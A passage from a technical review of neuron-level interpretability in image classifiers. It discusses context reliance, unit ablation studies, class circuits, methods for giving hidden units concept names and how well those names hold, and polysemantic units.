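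Neuhaus and colleagues take a position between the two. They accept that a network, like a person, may use context to become more confident, and call a feature harmful only if it is enough to produce the answer when the object is absent. Removing the positive contribution of every spurious combination from the class scores raised the robust ResNet-50's AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 57.4 to 56.8 per cent. Some of the new errors were on pictures labelled "puck" or "balance beam" in which cropping had removed the object, so the network had been right only because of the context.

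Training can make networks depend less on context with little or no loss of accuracy. Singla and colleagues trained networks on pictures with noise outside the core regions and penalised sensitivity to the noisy areas. Accuracy rose by 12 per cent on pictures with noisy surroundings and by 0.58 per cent on ordinary pictures. The usual training procedure had evidently made networks rely on context more than the task required.

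A hidden unit that fires for feeders, with or without a bird, is still a good feeder unit. If the network then predicts "hummingbird" too readily, the problem is the weight connecting the unit to that class. Similarly, the mountain unit is useful for predicting "volcano" but risky for predicting "marmot". It would be wrong to call the feeder unit a hummingbird unit because hummingbird pictures activate it.

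A unit's response may reflect an object's usual context even if the unit passes every background test. *Contextual associations represented both in neural networks and human behavior* reports that VGG-16 represents things that occur together, such as a bicycle and a cycle helmet, more similarly than unrelated things, such as a bicycle and a football. This held in every layer, although each object appeared alone on a white background. The study compared whole layers, but a single unit could also respond to both bicycles and helmets. Removing the road from the image would not change that unit's response, and labelling it "bicycle" or "helmet" would be wrong.

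## What happens to the network when a unit is removed?

A unit affects the network's output only through its connections to later layers, so it may respond strongly to a category but have little or no effect on the output. If w_ij is the weight from unit *j* to unit *i* in the next layer, setting unit *j*'s activation a_j to zero changes the input to unit *i* by −w_ij · a_j. The change is small if either the weight or the activation is small.

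Ablation measures the combined effect of these changes on the network's output. For a convolutional unit, researchers set the whole activation map to zero or another constant.

### Selective units and overall performance

*On the importance of single directions for generalization*, by Ari Morcos and colleagues at DeepMind, compared each unit's class selectivity with the damage caused by removing it. It measured selectivity with CCMAS, the index described earlier, and damage by the rise in the network's average error on test pictures. The networks were a small fully connected one trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional one trained on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

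For the digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, which is close to zero. For CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective units also did no more damage than removing others.

Depth probably accounts for some of the negative correlation, because units in early layers were both less selective and more damaging to remove. When Morcos and colleagues analysed each layer separately, most of the remaining correlation was in early layers, and later layers showed none. The later layers matter more for this question because most of the supposed object detectors are there.

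The researchers warned that studying highly selective units might be a misleading way to understand a network. They also noted that they had tested selectivity for classes, not features. A unit selective for wheels, a feature many classes share, could behave differently.

### Damage to particular classes

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment but measured accuracy for each class separately. They used AlexNet and ResNet-18, trained on either ImageNet or the 365 scene classes of Places365. In the Places version of AlexNet, conv5 unit 115 responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for "youth hostel" and by 15 for "bedroom". Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for "waterfall" by 50 points.

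Both datasets have the same number of test pictures in every class, so the overall loss is the average of the class losses:

overall loss = (loss on class 1 + … + loss on class *C*) / *C*.

A loss of 10 points on one of 365 classes lowers overall accuracy by 10 / 365, or 0.027 points. The two losses reported for the bed unit add up to 38 points, which lowers overall accuracy by 0.10 points. That is about half of the observed fall of 0.2 points, and the rest must come from other classes.

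This arithmetic explains how a unit can be important to a few classes and seem unimportant overall. It explains the CIFAR-10 result less well, because losing 10 points on one of ten classes would lower the average by a full point. In Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet, removing more selective units reduced overall accuracy less, but it reduced accuracy more on the class that suffered most.

For more than half of the units in conv5, removing the unit lowers accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Some of that drop could be chance, because it is the largest among 365 classes with 200 test pictures each. If removing a unit changed the outcome for a random 10 per cent of pictures, as often for the better as for the worse, the worst-hit class would still lose about 6 or 7 points.

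Chance probably doesn't explain the whole effect. For comparison, the researchers mixed a layer's units into random combinations, removed one combination at a time, and reversed the mixing. This generally hurt the worst-hit class less than removing a single unit did. The classes damaged by removing single units also made sense, as with beds and bedrooms.

Removing several units chosen to hurt one class did much more harm. Removing the five most damaging conv5 units lowered a class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing the ten most damaging lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units made almost no difference.

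Predicting which class will lose the most accuracy is harder. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to do this from a unit's overlap with labelled concepts, then tested it on units from two new networks. It was right for 38.7 per cent of those units, far better than guessing among 365 classes.

Removing a unit slightly improved recognition of some classes that had no obvious connection to it. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports a similar effect in an audio network, where disabling 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz improved recognition of country and pop. Gains like these also make losses harder to see in an overall average.

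### The units behind "ski resort"

Bau and colleagues applied the same approach to the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16 scene classifier, which has 512 units. They ranked the units by how much removing each one lowered accuracy on a given class in the training pictures, then removed whole groups and tested the classifier on new pictures. For "ski resort", the four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. The snow unit is the one Feucht and Bau describe.

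| Units removed | Balanced accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | Not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50 per cent, so 53.5 per cent is close to chance. The network has probably stopped answering "ski resort". If it rarely gives that label to other scenes, a balanced accuracy of 81.4 per cent means that it recognises about 63 per cent of ski resorts, and 53.5 per cent means about 7 per cent.

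The result was similar for other classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class brought its balanced accuracy down to 53.0 per cent on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 per cent.

Removing the 20 units must also have reduced accuracy on other classes, because overall accuracy fell by 0.7 points and the 56-point loss on ski resorts accounts for only 0.15 of that. With 365 classes and 20 important units for each, the average unit is in the top 20 for about 14 classes. Bau and colleagues also found that the units important to the most classes tended to match a labelled concept best. One would expect this of units for snow or trees, which help to identify many kinds of scene.

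The 20 units are clearly necessary for recognising ski resorts in this network, but the bottom row of the table doesn't show that they are enough to do so reliably. With only those units left in the layer, the network misclassified almost every picture, and it may have labelled many other scenes "ski resort". A balanced accuracy of 77.7 per cent could come from recognising 90 per cent of ski resorts while giving the same label to 35 per cent of everything else.

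### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation tests a network that developed with the unit in place. It can't show whether the network needed to develop such units at all. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, addressed this by changing what training rewards. They minimised

loss = classification error − α × (mean class selectivity of the hidden units),

so that a negative α discourages selectivity and a positive α encourages it. They trained 20 copies of each network at each setting.

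| Network | Mean selectivity divided by | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6 | +2.0 points |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 3 | No significant change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 | None |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | About 20 | About −2 points |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 5 | −0.5 points |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 10 | About −1 point |

Encouraging selectivity did more harm. Even the weakest setting significantly lowered ResNet-18's accuracy, and a strong setting cut it from about 52 to about 25 per cent.

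The penalty might move selectivity from single units to combinations of units instead of removing it. Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the weighted combination of units with the highest class selectivity. They found that this maximum also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. The network must separate the classes at its output, so it isn't surprising that these layers retain information about them.

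These results show that networks can classify small images well without highly class-selective units. An ordinary network may still depend on such units, even if it could have learned to classify well without them.

They also do not rule out units for common objects or materials. Suppose a unit detects grass perfectly, and grass appears equally often in half of Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes and never in the rest. The unit's class selectivity index would be only 0.34, slightly below ResNet-18's ordinary average of 0.35. A unit can therefore respond very selectively to a concept and still have a low class selectivity score.

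Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, extended both methods to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the training pictures. It then fell over the next few passes in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

In the early and middle layers, removing the most selective units did more damage at the start of training than later, though always less than removing random units. In the last group of layers, removing the selective units did more damage throughout training than removing random ones. Suppressing selectivity from the start lowered the network's final accuracy, but suppressing it from the fifth pass on made no substantial difference. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that the selective units in earlier layers are mostly left over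 from a crude solution the network used at first. This explanation doesn't apply to the last layers, where researchers have found most of the units they call object detectors.

### Why decoding and ablation disagree

A linear classifier can often identify a category from a group of units that the network hardly seems to need. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, tested this in AlexNet, VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet-101. For each class, they divided a layer's units into 16 equal groups by selectivity (the difference between a unit's mean activation for the class and for other classes) and by overall mean activation.

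They then tested each group by training a linear classifier to identify the class from the group's activations. They also set the whole group to zero and recorded how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking.

The linear classifiers did best with the groups of units most selective for the class and the groups most selective for other classes. But removing units selective for other classes did not affect the network's ability to recognise the class. Removing units that were both selective for the class and highly active harmed recognition most. In AlexNet's third convolutional layer, removing the most selective and active group lowered the correct answer's rank by nearly 300 places for pictures of bookcases. For pictures of the junco, a small bird, the drop never exceeded 60 places in any layer.

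The term −w_ij · a_j explains much of this pattern. Suppose a unit is active for most things but inactive for juncos. A linear classifier can use its inactivity as evidence of a junco. But the unit's activation is already zero on a picture of a junco, so setting it to zero changes nothing. Removing a weakly active unit makes little difference for the same reason. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from the ablation method, and the network may still use the unit's inactivity to recognize juncos even if ablation does no damage on junco pictures.

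Hayne and colleagues suggest that earlier studies ignored how active the units were and therefore found only a weak link between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it. A linear classifier shows what information the units contain, while ablation shows how removing them affects the network's answer.

### Spare units and unnatural values

Ablation can miss a unit's importance when other units do the same job. Suppose two snow units each add 5 to the score for "ski resort", which is 7 higher than the score for any other class. Removing either unit leaves "ski resort" ahead by 2, so neither seems to matter, but removing both puts it behind by 3. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that different units represented some features redundantly. After about 80 per cent of the filters in a network's most important layers were removed, its accuracy could still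 recover to within 4 percentage points of the original.

How a network is trained affects how much it depends on single units. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet using dropout, which switched off a random half of the conv5 units at each training step. Removing a single conv5 unit from this network did much less damage to any one class than it did without dropout, while removing a conv4 unit did more. The conv5 units also matched fewer labelled concepts. A small effect from removing one unit may mean that the network has spread the same information over many units.

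Ablation can also exaggerate a unit's importance by giving later layers a combination of values that never occurred in training. Zero is an ordinary value for a unit that is inactive on most pictures, but it may be very unusual when the picture shows a bed and all the other bed-related units are active. In Morcos and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, fixing the unit at its average instead did more damage than setting it to zero, perhaps because this made normally inactive units slightly active on every picture.

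### What the removed unit carried

Even when removing a unit really does lower accuracy, the drop doesn't show what the unit encoded. If accuracy falls for "school bus", for example, the unit could respond to buses in general, only to school buses, or to roads.

The classes that lose accuracy when a unit is removed help show what the unit encodes. If accuracy falls for trolleybuses and minibuses as well as school buses, the unit probably isn't specific to school buses. One of Zhou and colleagues' ImageNet units responded to commercial signs on a white background, and removing it reduced accuracy on "ambulance", "tow truck" and "pop bottle". These classes have little in common except lettering on a plain surface, so the unit seems to encode a visual feature rather than a category.

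An object is harder to separate from its context by ablation, because the same classes may depend on both. One could repeat the ablation on edited pictures, such as a school bus in a showroom. Removing a road unit should then have little effect on accuracy, while removing a bus unit should still reduce it.

In networks that generate pictures, one can see directly what disappears when units are removed. Bau and colleagues took a network that generates pictures of churches and removed the 20 units that best matched trees. The area covered by trees fell by 53.3 per cent, while the buildings remained and walls that the trees had hidden became visible. A classifier outputs only class scores, so the same experiment can't show whether it lost the tree or something that usually accompanies trees.

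### Circuits for whole classes

Recent studies have looked for everything a network needs to recognise one class, rather than judging units one at a time. Andrade and Konkle (2025), in *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, did this for each of AlexNet's 1,000 output units. They estimated how much every connection contributed to the unit's activation, then set the least important connections to zero until the network became noticeably worse at recognising the class. They called the remaining connections the class's circuit.

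On new pictures, the circuits averaged 47.5 per cent accuracy after correction for false alarms, compared with 52.3 per cent for the full network. Their average sparsity, the share of connections removed, was 45.3 per cent. A typical class therefore needed more than half of the network's connections to keep about nine-tenths of its accuracy, although Andrade and Konkle describe the circuits as surprisingly sparse.

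Most pairs of circuits overlapped heavily, though some were fairly distinct. Some overlap is inevitable in circuits this large. Two circuits that each kept a random 55 per cent of the connections would share about 38 per cent of the connections that either one used.

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) looked for circuits made of units instead of connections in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. The network had 74,160 nodes, most of them single units. For each of 100 classes, Zhang searched for a small set of nodes that could reproduce the network's decisions about the class, including its mistakes, when every other node was fixed at its average value.

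Transformers repeatedly rescale their activations, so ablating many nodes strengthens the remaining ones, and a few nodes can then seem to have the effect of many. Zhang limited the rescaling to prevent this.

The average circuit contained 15 per cent of the nodes, or about 11,000. About 2,000 nodes appeared in at least 90 of the 100 circuits, roughly 14 times as many as in random circuits of the same sizes. Circuits for related classes overlapped more than those for unrelated ones.

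Zhang then tested the circuits by deleting 70 per cent of the network's weights and restoring some of those that connected nodes within a class's circuit. This reversed most of the damage to the classes, and did far more than restoring the same number of weights elsewhere. The circuits therefore contain much of what the network needs to recognise each class. They are also far larger than the 20 units for "ski resort", partly because Bau and colleagues removed units from only one layer.

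## How are units given concept names, and how far do the names hold?

The snow and tree units that helped a network recognise ski resorts got their names from Network Dissection, which gives each unit one name from a fixed list. Later methods combine concepts or use much larger vocabularies, but researchers still have to check whether the names are right.

### Four ways to choose a name

"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" (Mu and Andreas, 2020) uses Network Dissection's labelled pictures and overlap score (IoU), but joins concepts with logical operators such as AND, OR and NOT. Suppose a unit is active over 200 pixels, 100 on dogs and 100 on horses, and the pictures contain 200 pixels of each animal. "Dog" has an IoU of 100 / 300, or 0.33, while "dog OR horse" has 200 / 400, or 0.5, so the longer name describes the unit better. But allowing longer formulas means testing far more candidates,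 so some will score well by chance.

MILAN (2022) writes a description instead of choosing a label. It uses a captioning network trained on descriptions that people wrote, and searches for the description *d* with the highest weighted pointwise mutual information:

log p(d | the unit's top pictures) − λ log p(d).

The first term rewards descriptions that fit the images that most strongly activate the unit. The second penalises descriptions that would fit almost any image, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

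CLIP-Dissect (2023) names units without needing labeled pictures. It uses CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, to score how well each picture fits each word on a list. It then chooses the word whose scores best match the unit's activations to those pictures.

*Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) used a different method, Concept Induction. A reasoning program searches a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia for one that separates the pictures that activate a unit from those that don't.

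The table draws partly on a comparison of naming methods by Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*.

| Method | What goes in | What it maximises | What limits the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional explanations | Activation maps and pictures with outlined concepts | IoU | The labelled concepts and their combinations |
| MILAN | The unit's top pictures and a captioning network | Weighted pointwise mutual information | What the captioning network learned to describe |
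| CLIP-Dissect | Activations, unlabelled pictures, CLIP and a word list | A softened version of the same measure | The word list, often 20,000 common English words, and what CLIP recognises |
| Concept Induction | Activations, pictures with lists of objects, and a class hierarchy | Coverage, the share of pictures sorted correctly | Classes that the program can reach from the listed objects |

### Concept Induction, step by step

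Dalal and colleagues trained a ResNet50V2 to sort photographs from the ADE20K dataset into ten scene classes, including "street", "highway", "bedroom" and "kitchen". They then tried to name the 64 units of a fully connected layer near the output.

They ran 1,370 photographs through the network and recorded each unit's highest activation, which was 10.90 for unit 1. Photographs that reached at least 80 per cent of the unit's maximum (8.72 for unit 1) formed the positive set P, and those at or below 20 per cent (2.18) formed the negative set N. The method excluded the photographs in between.

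Each photograph entered the search only as a list of the objects that people had labelled in it. The program linked each object to the class with the same name in the Wikipedia hierarchy, but did not use the photograph's scene label. It then looked for a class, or a combination of classes, that described the pictures in P but not those in N. The score for a candidate *E* was

coverage(E) = (pictures in P that E describes + pictures in N that E doesn't describe) / (all pictures in P and N).

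The best candidate for unit 1 was "crosswalk", with a coverage of 0.994, although some of the positive pictures may not have shown a crosswalk.

Coverage is a weak guide when P is much smaller than N. With 10 pictures in P and 990 in N, a candidate that described none of them would score 0.99. Coverage is the same as ordinary accuracy, which failed both sanity checks by Oikarinen and colleagues because most of the score comes from pictures that neither show the concept nor activate the unit. The name "paper towels AND jar" had a coverage of 0.999 for unit 60, but none of the 87 new pictures found for that name activated the unit.

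### Testing a name on new pictures

The test on new pictures was therefore more informative. The researchers searched Google Images for each name and ran the results through the network. For "crosswalk", 165 of 186 pictures (88.7 per cent) activated unit 1, compared with 28.9 per cent of the pictures retrieved for other names. They called a name confirmed if at least 80 per cent of its pictures activated the unit, regardless of how many other pictures did.

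*On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) gives the same percentages and describes them as shares of pictures above 80 per cent of the unit's maximum. That description can't be right. Of the 47 crosswalk pictures held back for a final test, 91.5 per cent activated unit 1. If all of those had exceeded the 80 per cent threshold of 8.72, the mean would be at least about 8, but the reported mean is 4.17. A later paper from the same group lists the percentages as shares above zero, which fits the means, so the test counted any activation.

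Pictures activated 50 of the 64 units, and 20 of these units received confirmed names. The table shows six of the 20 and two that failed:

| Unit | Name | Name's own pictures that activate the unit | Other pictures that activate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Open fireplace AND coffee table | 88.5% | 16.4% |
| 16 | Mountain AND bushes | 87.0% | 25.0% |
| 1 | Crosswalk | 88.7% | 28.9% |
| 22 | Skyscraper | 99.4% | 54.9% |
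| 48 | Road | 100.0% | 73.9% |
| 43 | Central reservation | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| 50 | Night table (not confirmed) | 65.6% | 62.7% |
| 20 | Fire hydrant (not confirmed) | 5.7% | 13.2% |

The median false-positive rate for the 20 confirmed names was about 60 per cent. Informedness, or recall minus the false-positive rate, ranged from 0.72 for the fireplace unit to 0.11 for the central-reservation unit. On the held-back pictures, activations were significantly higher for a name's own pictures than for others for all 20 names except "building". This supports the claim that the units respond to the things they are named after, but not the stronger claim that they detect them.

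The 80 per cent rule measures only recall. Oikarinen and colleagues, who call this measure precision, found that it can't detect when a name is too narrow. A unit that responded to every street would be accepted as a crosswalk unit if the crosswalk pictures showed streets.

### Street scenes and bedrooms

Dalal and colleagues also used CLIP-Dissect and the language model GPT-4 to name the units. They gave GPT-4 lists of the objects in pictures that activated a unit and in pictures that did not, and asked which objects or "general scenario" distinguished the activating pictures. The names "Street Scene" and "Bedroom" in their results come from GPT-4, not from Concept Induction.

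In the next table, the first percentage is the share of held-out pictures for the unit's assigned name that activated the unit, and the second is the share of other pictures that did.

| Unit | Concept Induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | Road AND car: 100.0%, 47.7% | Bedroom: not confirmed | Street Scene: 95.2%, 42.9% |
| 3 | Night table: 100.0%, 55.7% | Dresser: 93.0%, 64.6% | Bedroom: 97.6%, 63.4% |
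| 49 | Footboard AND chain: 84.4%, 66.4% | Bedroom: 97.5%, 55.8% | Bedroom: 95.2%, 35.0% |

The network learned to output classes such as "street" and "bedroom", and this layer is near the output, so some of these units may well respond to scenes rather than objects. But "road AND car" fits unit 51 about as well as "Street Scene". Concept Induction received only object labels, while GPT-4 was invited to name scenes, so the two methods would probably give different names even to a unit that responded to all streets and nothing else. Testing unit 51 on images of a car in a showroom and a street without cars would give better evidence of what it encodes than either name.

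Unit 49 is a slightly stronger candidate for a scene unit. CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4 both named it "bedroom", and in both tests it responded to a larger share of the pictures retrieved for that name than of those retrieved for "footboard AND chain". But the false-positive rate for "bedroom" was 55.8 per cent in one test and 35.0 per cent in the other. False positives were measured on the pictures retrieved for each method's other names, so the rates can't be compared across methods.

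Neither scene name would reliably describe what activates its unit. If all ten scene classes were equally common and the rates in the table held, only about 20 per cent of the pictures that activated unit 51 would be street scenes, and about 15 per cent of those that activated unit 3 would be bedrooms.

Dalal and colleagues conclude that Concept Induction did best, partly because it produced 19 different confirmed names, compared with 14 for GPT-4 and five for CLIP-Dissect. But GPT-4 did best by number of units with confirmed names, with 27, compared with 20 for Concept Induction and eight for CLIP-Dissect. If several units respond to streets, a method should give them all the same name, so counting different names is a questionable way to compare methods.

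### Error margins

Since a confirmed name could come with a high false-positive rate, Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, proposed reporting that rate as the name's "error margin". They measured it at four thresholds, for single units and for groups of units active together:

| Name | Units | Above zero | Above 20% of maximum | Above 40% | Above 60% |
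|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central reservation | 43 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 19.7% | 2.9% |
| Skyscraper | 54 | 70.4% | 26.9% | 7.1% | 0.9% |
| Skyscraper | 22, 54 and 63 together | 29.1% | 3.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The three skyscraper units together are a much better indicator of skyscrapers than any one of them alone. Each unit alone had a false-positive rate above 50 per cent. Requiring all three to be active lowered the rate to 29.1 per cent, while 95.4 per cent of skyscraper pictures still met this requirement.

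Raising the threshold reduces false positives but also excludes more pictures that do show the concept, which the error margin doesn't measure. For "crosswalk", the false-positive rate fell from 28.2 per cent for activations above zero to 1.5 per cent for activations above 40 per cent of the maximum. But 40 per cent of unit 1's maximum is 4.36, and the median activation for the held-back crosswalk pictures was 4.13, so more than half of those pictures would fall below the threshold.

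The researchers checked the margins on 1,050 ADE20K photographs, after paying people to fill in missing labels. They report that the rates from Google Images held or even improved. But only 72 of 132 comparisons showed a significantly lower rate on ADE20K, and the pooled tests included only those 72. The rate for "buffet" at the 20 per cent threshold was 12.4 per cent on Google's pictures and 25.8 per cent on ADE20K. The rate for "crosswalk" rose from 6.8 to 16.4 per cent, perhaps because ADE20K has many streets without crosswalks.

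In explaining the margin, they also wrongly suggest that when the buffet unit exceeds the 20 per cent threshold, the detection is wrong in at most about 12.4 per cent of cases. But 12.4 per cent is the share of pictures without buffets for which the unit exceeds the threshold. If 10 of 1,000 pictures show a buffet and the unit detects all 10, it will also fire for about 123 of the other 990, so about 92 per cent of its detections will be wrong.

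### The 2026 case study

Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026) repeated the procedure with a different dataset (SUN2012) and network (InceptionV3) in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*. The network again had ten scene classes, and the researchers again examined 64 units. They confirmed names for 32 units, 29 of which had significantly higher activations for pictures of the named concept than for other pictures.

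Six units had the name "snowy mountain", also one of the ten trained classes. Each responded to at least 92.5 per cent of the snowy-mountain pictures in the first test. This fits the idea that units near the output respond to trained scenes, but people also outline snowy mountains as objects in photographs, so the name doesn't show whether the units respond to a scene or an object. Another unit had the name "broccoli AND cheese". Recognising that particular dish is unlikely to help a classifier identify scenes such as kitchens and dining rooms, so the unit may respond to food in general, or to a colour or texture that the pictures share.

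The study shows that the procedure yields confirmed names on a second network, but it uses the same one-sided 80 per cent rule. Readers can't safely compare its false-positive rates with those in the 2024 papers, because its text defines the rate for non-target pictures differently, as how often *other* units respond to the same pictures.

### Comparisons between naming methods

To compare naming methods, Kopf and colleagues used a text-to-image model to generate pictures of each name. They then measured how strongly the unit with that name responded to these pictures and to ordinary photographs from the validation set. One score was AUC, here the chance that a generated picture activates the unit more strongly than a random photograph. The other was the difference between the two mean activations, divided by the spread of activations for the photographs.

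As a check, they scored output units, whose correct names are known. The correct names had a mean AUC of at least 0.98 in all four networks, while random names scored between 0.44 and 0.49. For hidden units in the second-to-last layer, CLIP-Dissect's names scored between 0.78 and 0.95 across six networks, and MILAN's between 0.44 and 0.65. The test may be unfair to MILAN, because it produced names such as "white areas" and "similar patterns", which an image generator can hardly draw.

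The third method in that comparison, INVERT, chooses labelled concepts to maximise AUC and scored between 0.73 and 0.96. These scores may be inflated because the benchmark measures almost the same thing that INVERT maximises.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to revise a unit's name repeatedly. The model receives the names tried so far, with their scores, and generates another. An image generator then makes five pictures from the new name, and the unit's mean activation on them is the name's score. After ten rounds, the model also generates a more general name based on the best three. For one unit, early candidates included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the final name was "weightlifting".

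The researchers compared LINE with three other methods on 100 units from each of six networks. One of these, Describe-and-Dissect (DnD), captions cropped parts of the pictures that activate a unit most and has a language model summarise the captions. Besides AUC, the researchers calculated the correlation between a unit's activations and another network's estimate of how well each picture fits the unit's name.

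| Method | Mean AUC | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 0.024 |
| DnD | 0.76 | 0.041 |

On average, the name LINE selected was missing from its starting vocabulary for 25 per cent of units, so a fixed list can easily miss a better name. LINE is similarly limited by the ImageNet labels it starts from. It never found "graduation attire" for one unit, probably because none of those labels led towards it.

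The names look much better by AUC than by correlation. A correlation of 0.047 means that a linear prediction from the name would explain about 0.2 per cent of the variation in a unit's activation. Imperfect estimates of fit lower the correlation even for a good name, but a high AUC clearly doesn't mean that a name predicts the unit's activation across ordinary pictures. The ranking of methods also depends on the measure, since DnD had the highest correlation on both networks trained on Places365, though LINE had the highest AUC.

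Neither score used by Kopf and colleagues passes both of Oikarinen and colleagues' checks, as Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge. Both scores rate narrow names too highly. If a unit responds to all dogs, generated pictures of beagles will activate it more strongly than almost every photograph in a general collection, so "beagle" will get nearly the same AUC as "dog".

In a second test, Oikarinen and colleagues used units with known functions, mostly output units, to score how consistently each measure ranked correct names above incorrect ones. A perfect score was 1. Correlation did best at 0.88, compared with 0.76 for the version of AUC used by Kopf and colleagues, 0.70 for the difference between means, and 0.67 for the old practice of judging only the top pictures. Correlation is therefore the safer basis for comparing methods, even though its values for hidden units are low.

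### Does a matching name mean that the network has the concept?

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) argues that even an accurate name doesn't establish that a unit represents a concept. On his account, part of a network represents a concept only if it activates for instances of the concept and removing or changing it alters the concept's role in the network's predictions. Someone who has the concept of addition can add numbers they haven't seen before. By analogy, a unit for "bus" should play the role in the network that recognising buses plays.

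Part of his objection is that networks may rely on patterns that predict a class well but that people neither use nor have words for. Adding noise too faint for people to notice can make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon, which suggests that the classifier relies on such patterns. A naming method will still return the closest available word, and people looking at the pictures tend to find the concepts they already know.

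Correlated concepts are a problem even with a perfect vocabulary. Freiesleben gives the example of a collection in which basketballs are the only orange objects. His point is about concept vectors, which combine many units, but it also applies to single units. Oikarinen and colleagues show that nearly all existing scores depend only on the unit's activation for each picture (or pixel) and whether the concept is present there. If "basketball" and "orange" are present in exactly the same places, each of these scores is the same for both. Only new pictures, such as one of a blue basketball or an orange (the fruit), can separate them.

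Defenders of concept names have several replies. Olah and colleagues examined many units through synthesised images. Freiesleben reports that they see units as storing separate concepts and the connections between units as a kind of logical reasoning. He also cites the philosopher Räz, who finds the evidence for concepts in single units compelling but wants researchers to confirm it with a variety of methods. Oikarinen and colleagues rely on a much weaker claim, that a name is a readable approximation of which inputs activate a unit. That approximation can be good or bad whether or not the network has the human concept.

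The weaker claim avoids the philosophical objection, but the correlation problem remains, because a name that fits only one collection of pictures will lead to wrong predictions on another. Editing pictures helps with this problem. Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image generator to remove the named object from photographs while keeping the rest of the scene. Removing a volcano or a steam train brought the activation of the unit with that name close to zero. These are selected examples, and in other cases the edit failed or left artefacts, but they are better evidence for an object name than unedited pictures, however many there are.

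Freiesleben's second requirement calls for ablation. He doubts that removing all 37 units that Network Dissection matched to "airplane" in a ResNet would do much harm, because removing one unit usually does little. That inference is weak, since removing a group of units can do far more harm than removing one, as it did for "ski resort". But the researchers chose the ski resort units for their effect on the class, not for sharing a name. A direct test would remove every unit with the same name and check whether the network lost that concept and little else. The tree units in the network that generates churches nearly pass this test, though about half of the trees remained after the units were removed. Freiesleben calls such work a strong step.

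## Why does one unit respond to several unrelated things?

Naming methods usually give each unit one name, but no single name seems to fit some units, which are called polysemantic. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) reports examples from the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The pictures that activated unit 1929 most strongly showed lipsticks and wild boars. Unit 915 responded to badgers and to the ketchup and mustard in hot dogs, and unit 1381 to printed letters and orcas. Either one unit carries several separate signals, or the pictures share something that people fail to notice.

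### Early examples

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) described some of the first examples of units that respond to several kinds of picture in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, using a network almost identical to AlexNet. For each hidden unit, they took the 1,000 pictures out of 50,000 that activated it most strongly and sorted them into ten clusters. They averaged 15 pictures from the middle of each cluster and used the blurred result as the starting point for activation maximisation. If a unit responds to several kinds of picture, different starting points should lead to different final images.

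The different images that activated an output unit usually belonged to one class. Optimizing an image to activate the "restaurant" unit produced dining rooms from some starting points and plates of food from others. These look nothing alike but belong to the same class, so the unit is multifaceted rather than polysemantic.

The top 15 pictures for one unit in layer fc6 included turtles, scuba divers, sharks and whales, which suggests that the unit responds to things underwater. But the clusters from its top 1,000 pictures also contained bells, human faces and trucks. The final image looked like a turtle with goggles, whatever the starting point.

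In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generated several images for a unit at once, using a reward for differences between the images. For one unit in GoogLeNet, the images showed cats, foxes and cars. The reward can also add unrelated details, such as eyes, so researchers need to check these images against photographs.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues wrote in *Zoom In* (2020) that puzzling units usually turn out to have a simple explanation, but that networks also often contain polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, describes a unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. According to the site, as far as anyone can tell, the unit isn't responding to a feature that cats and cars share.

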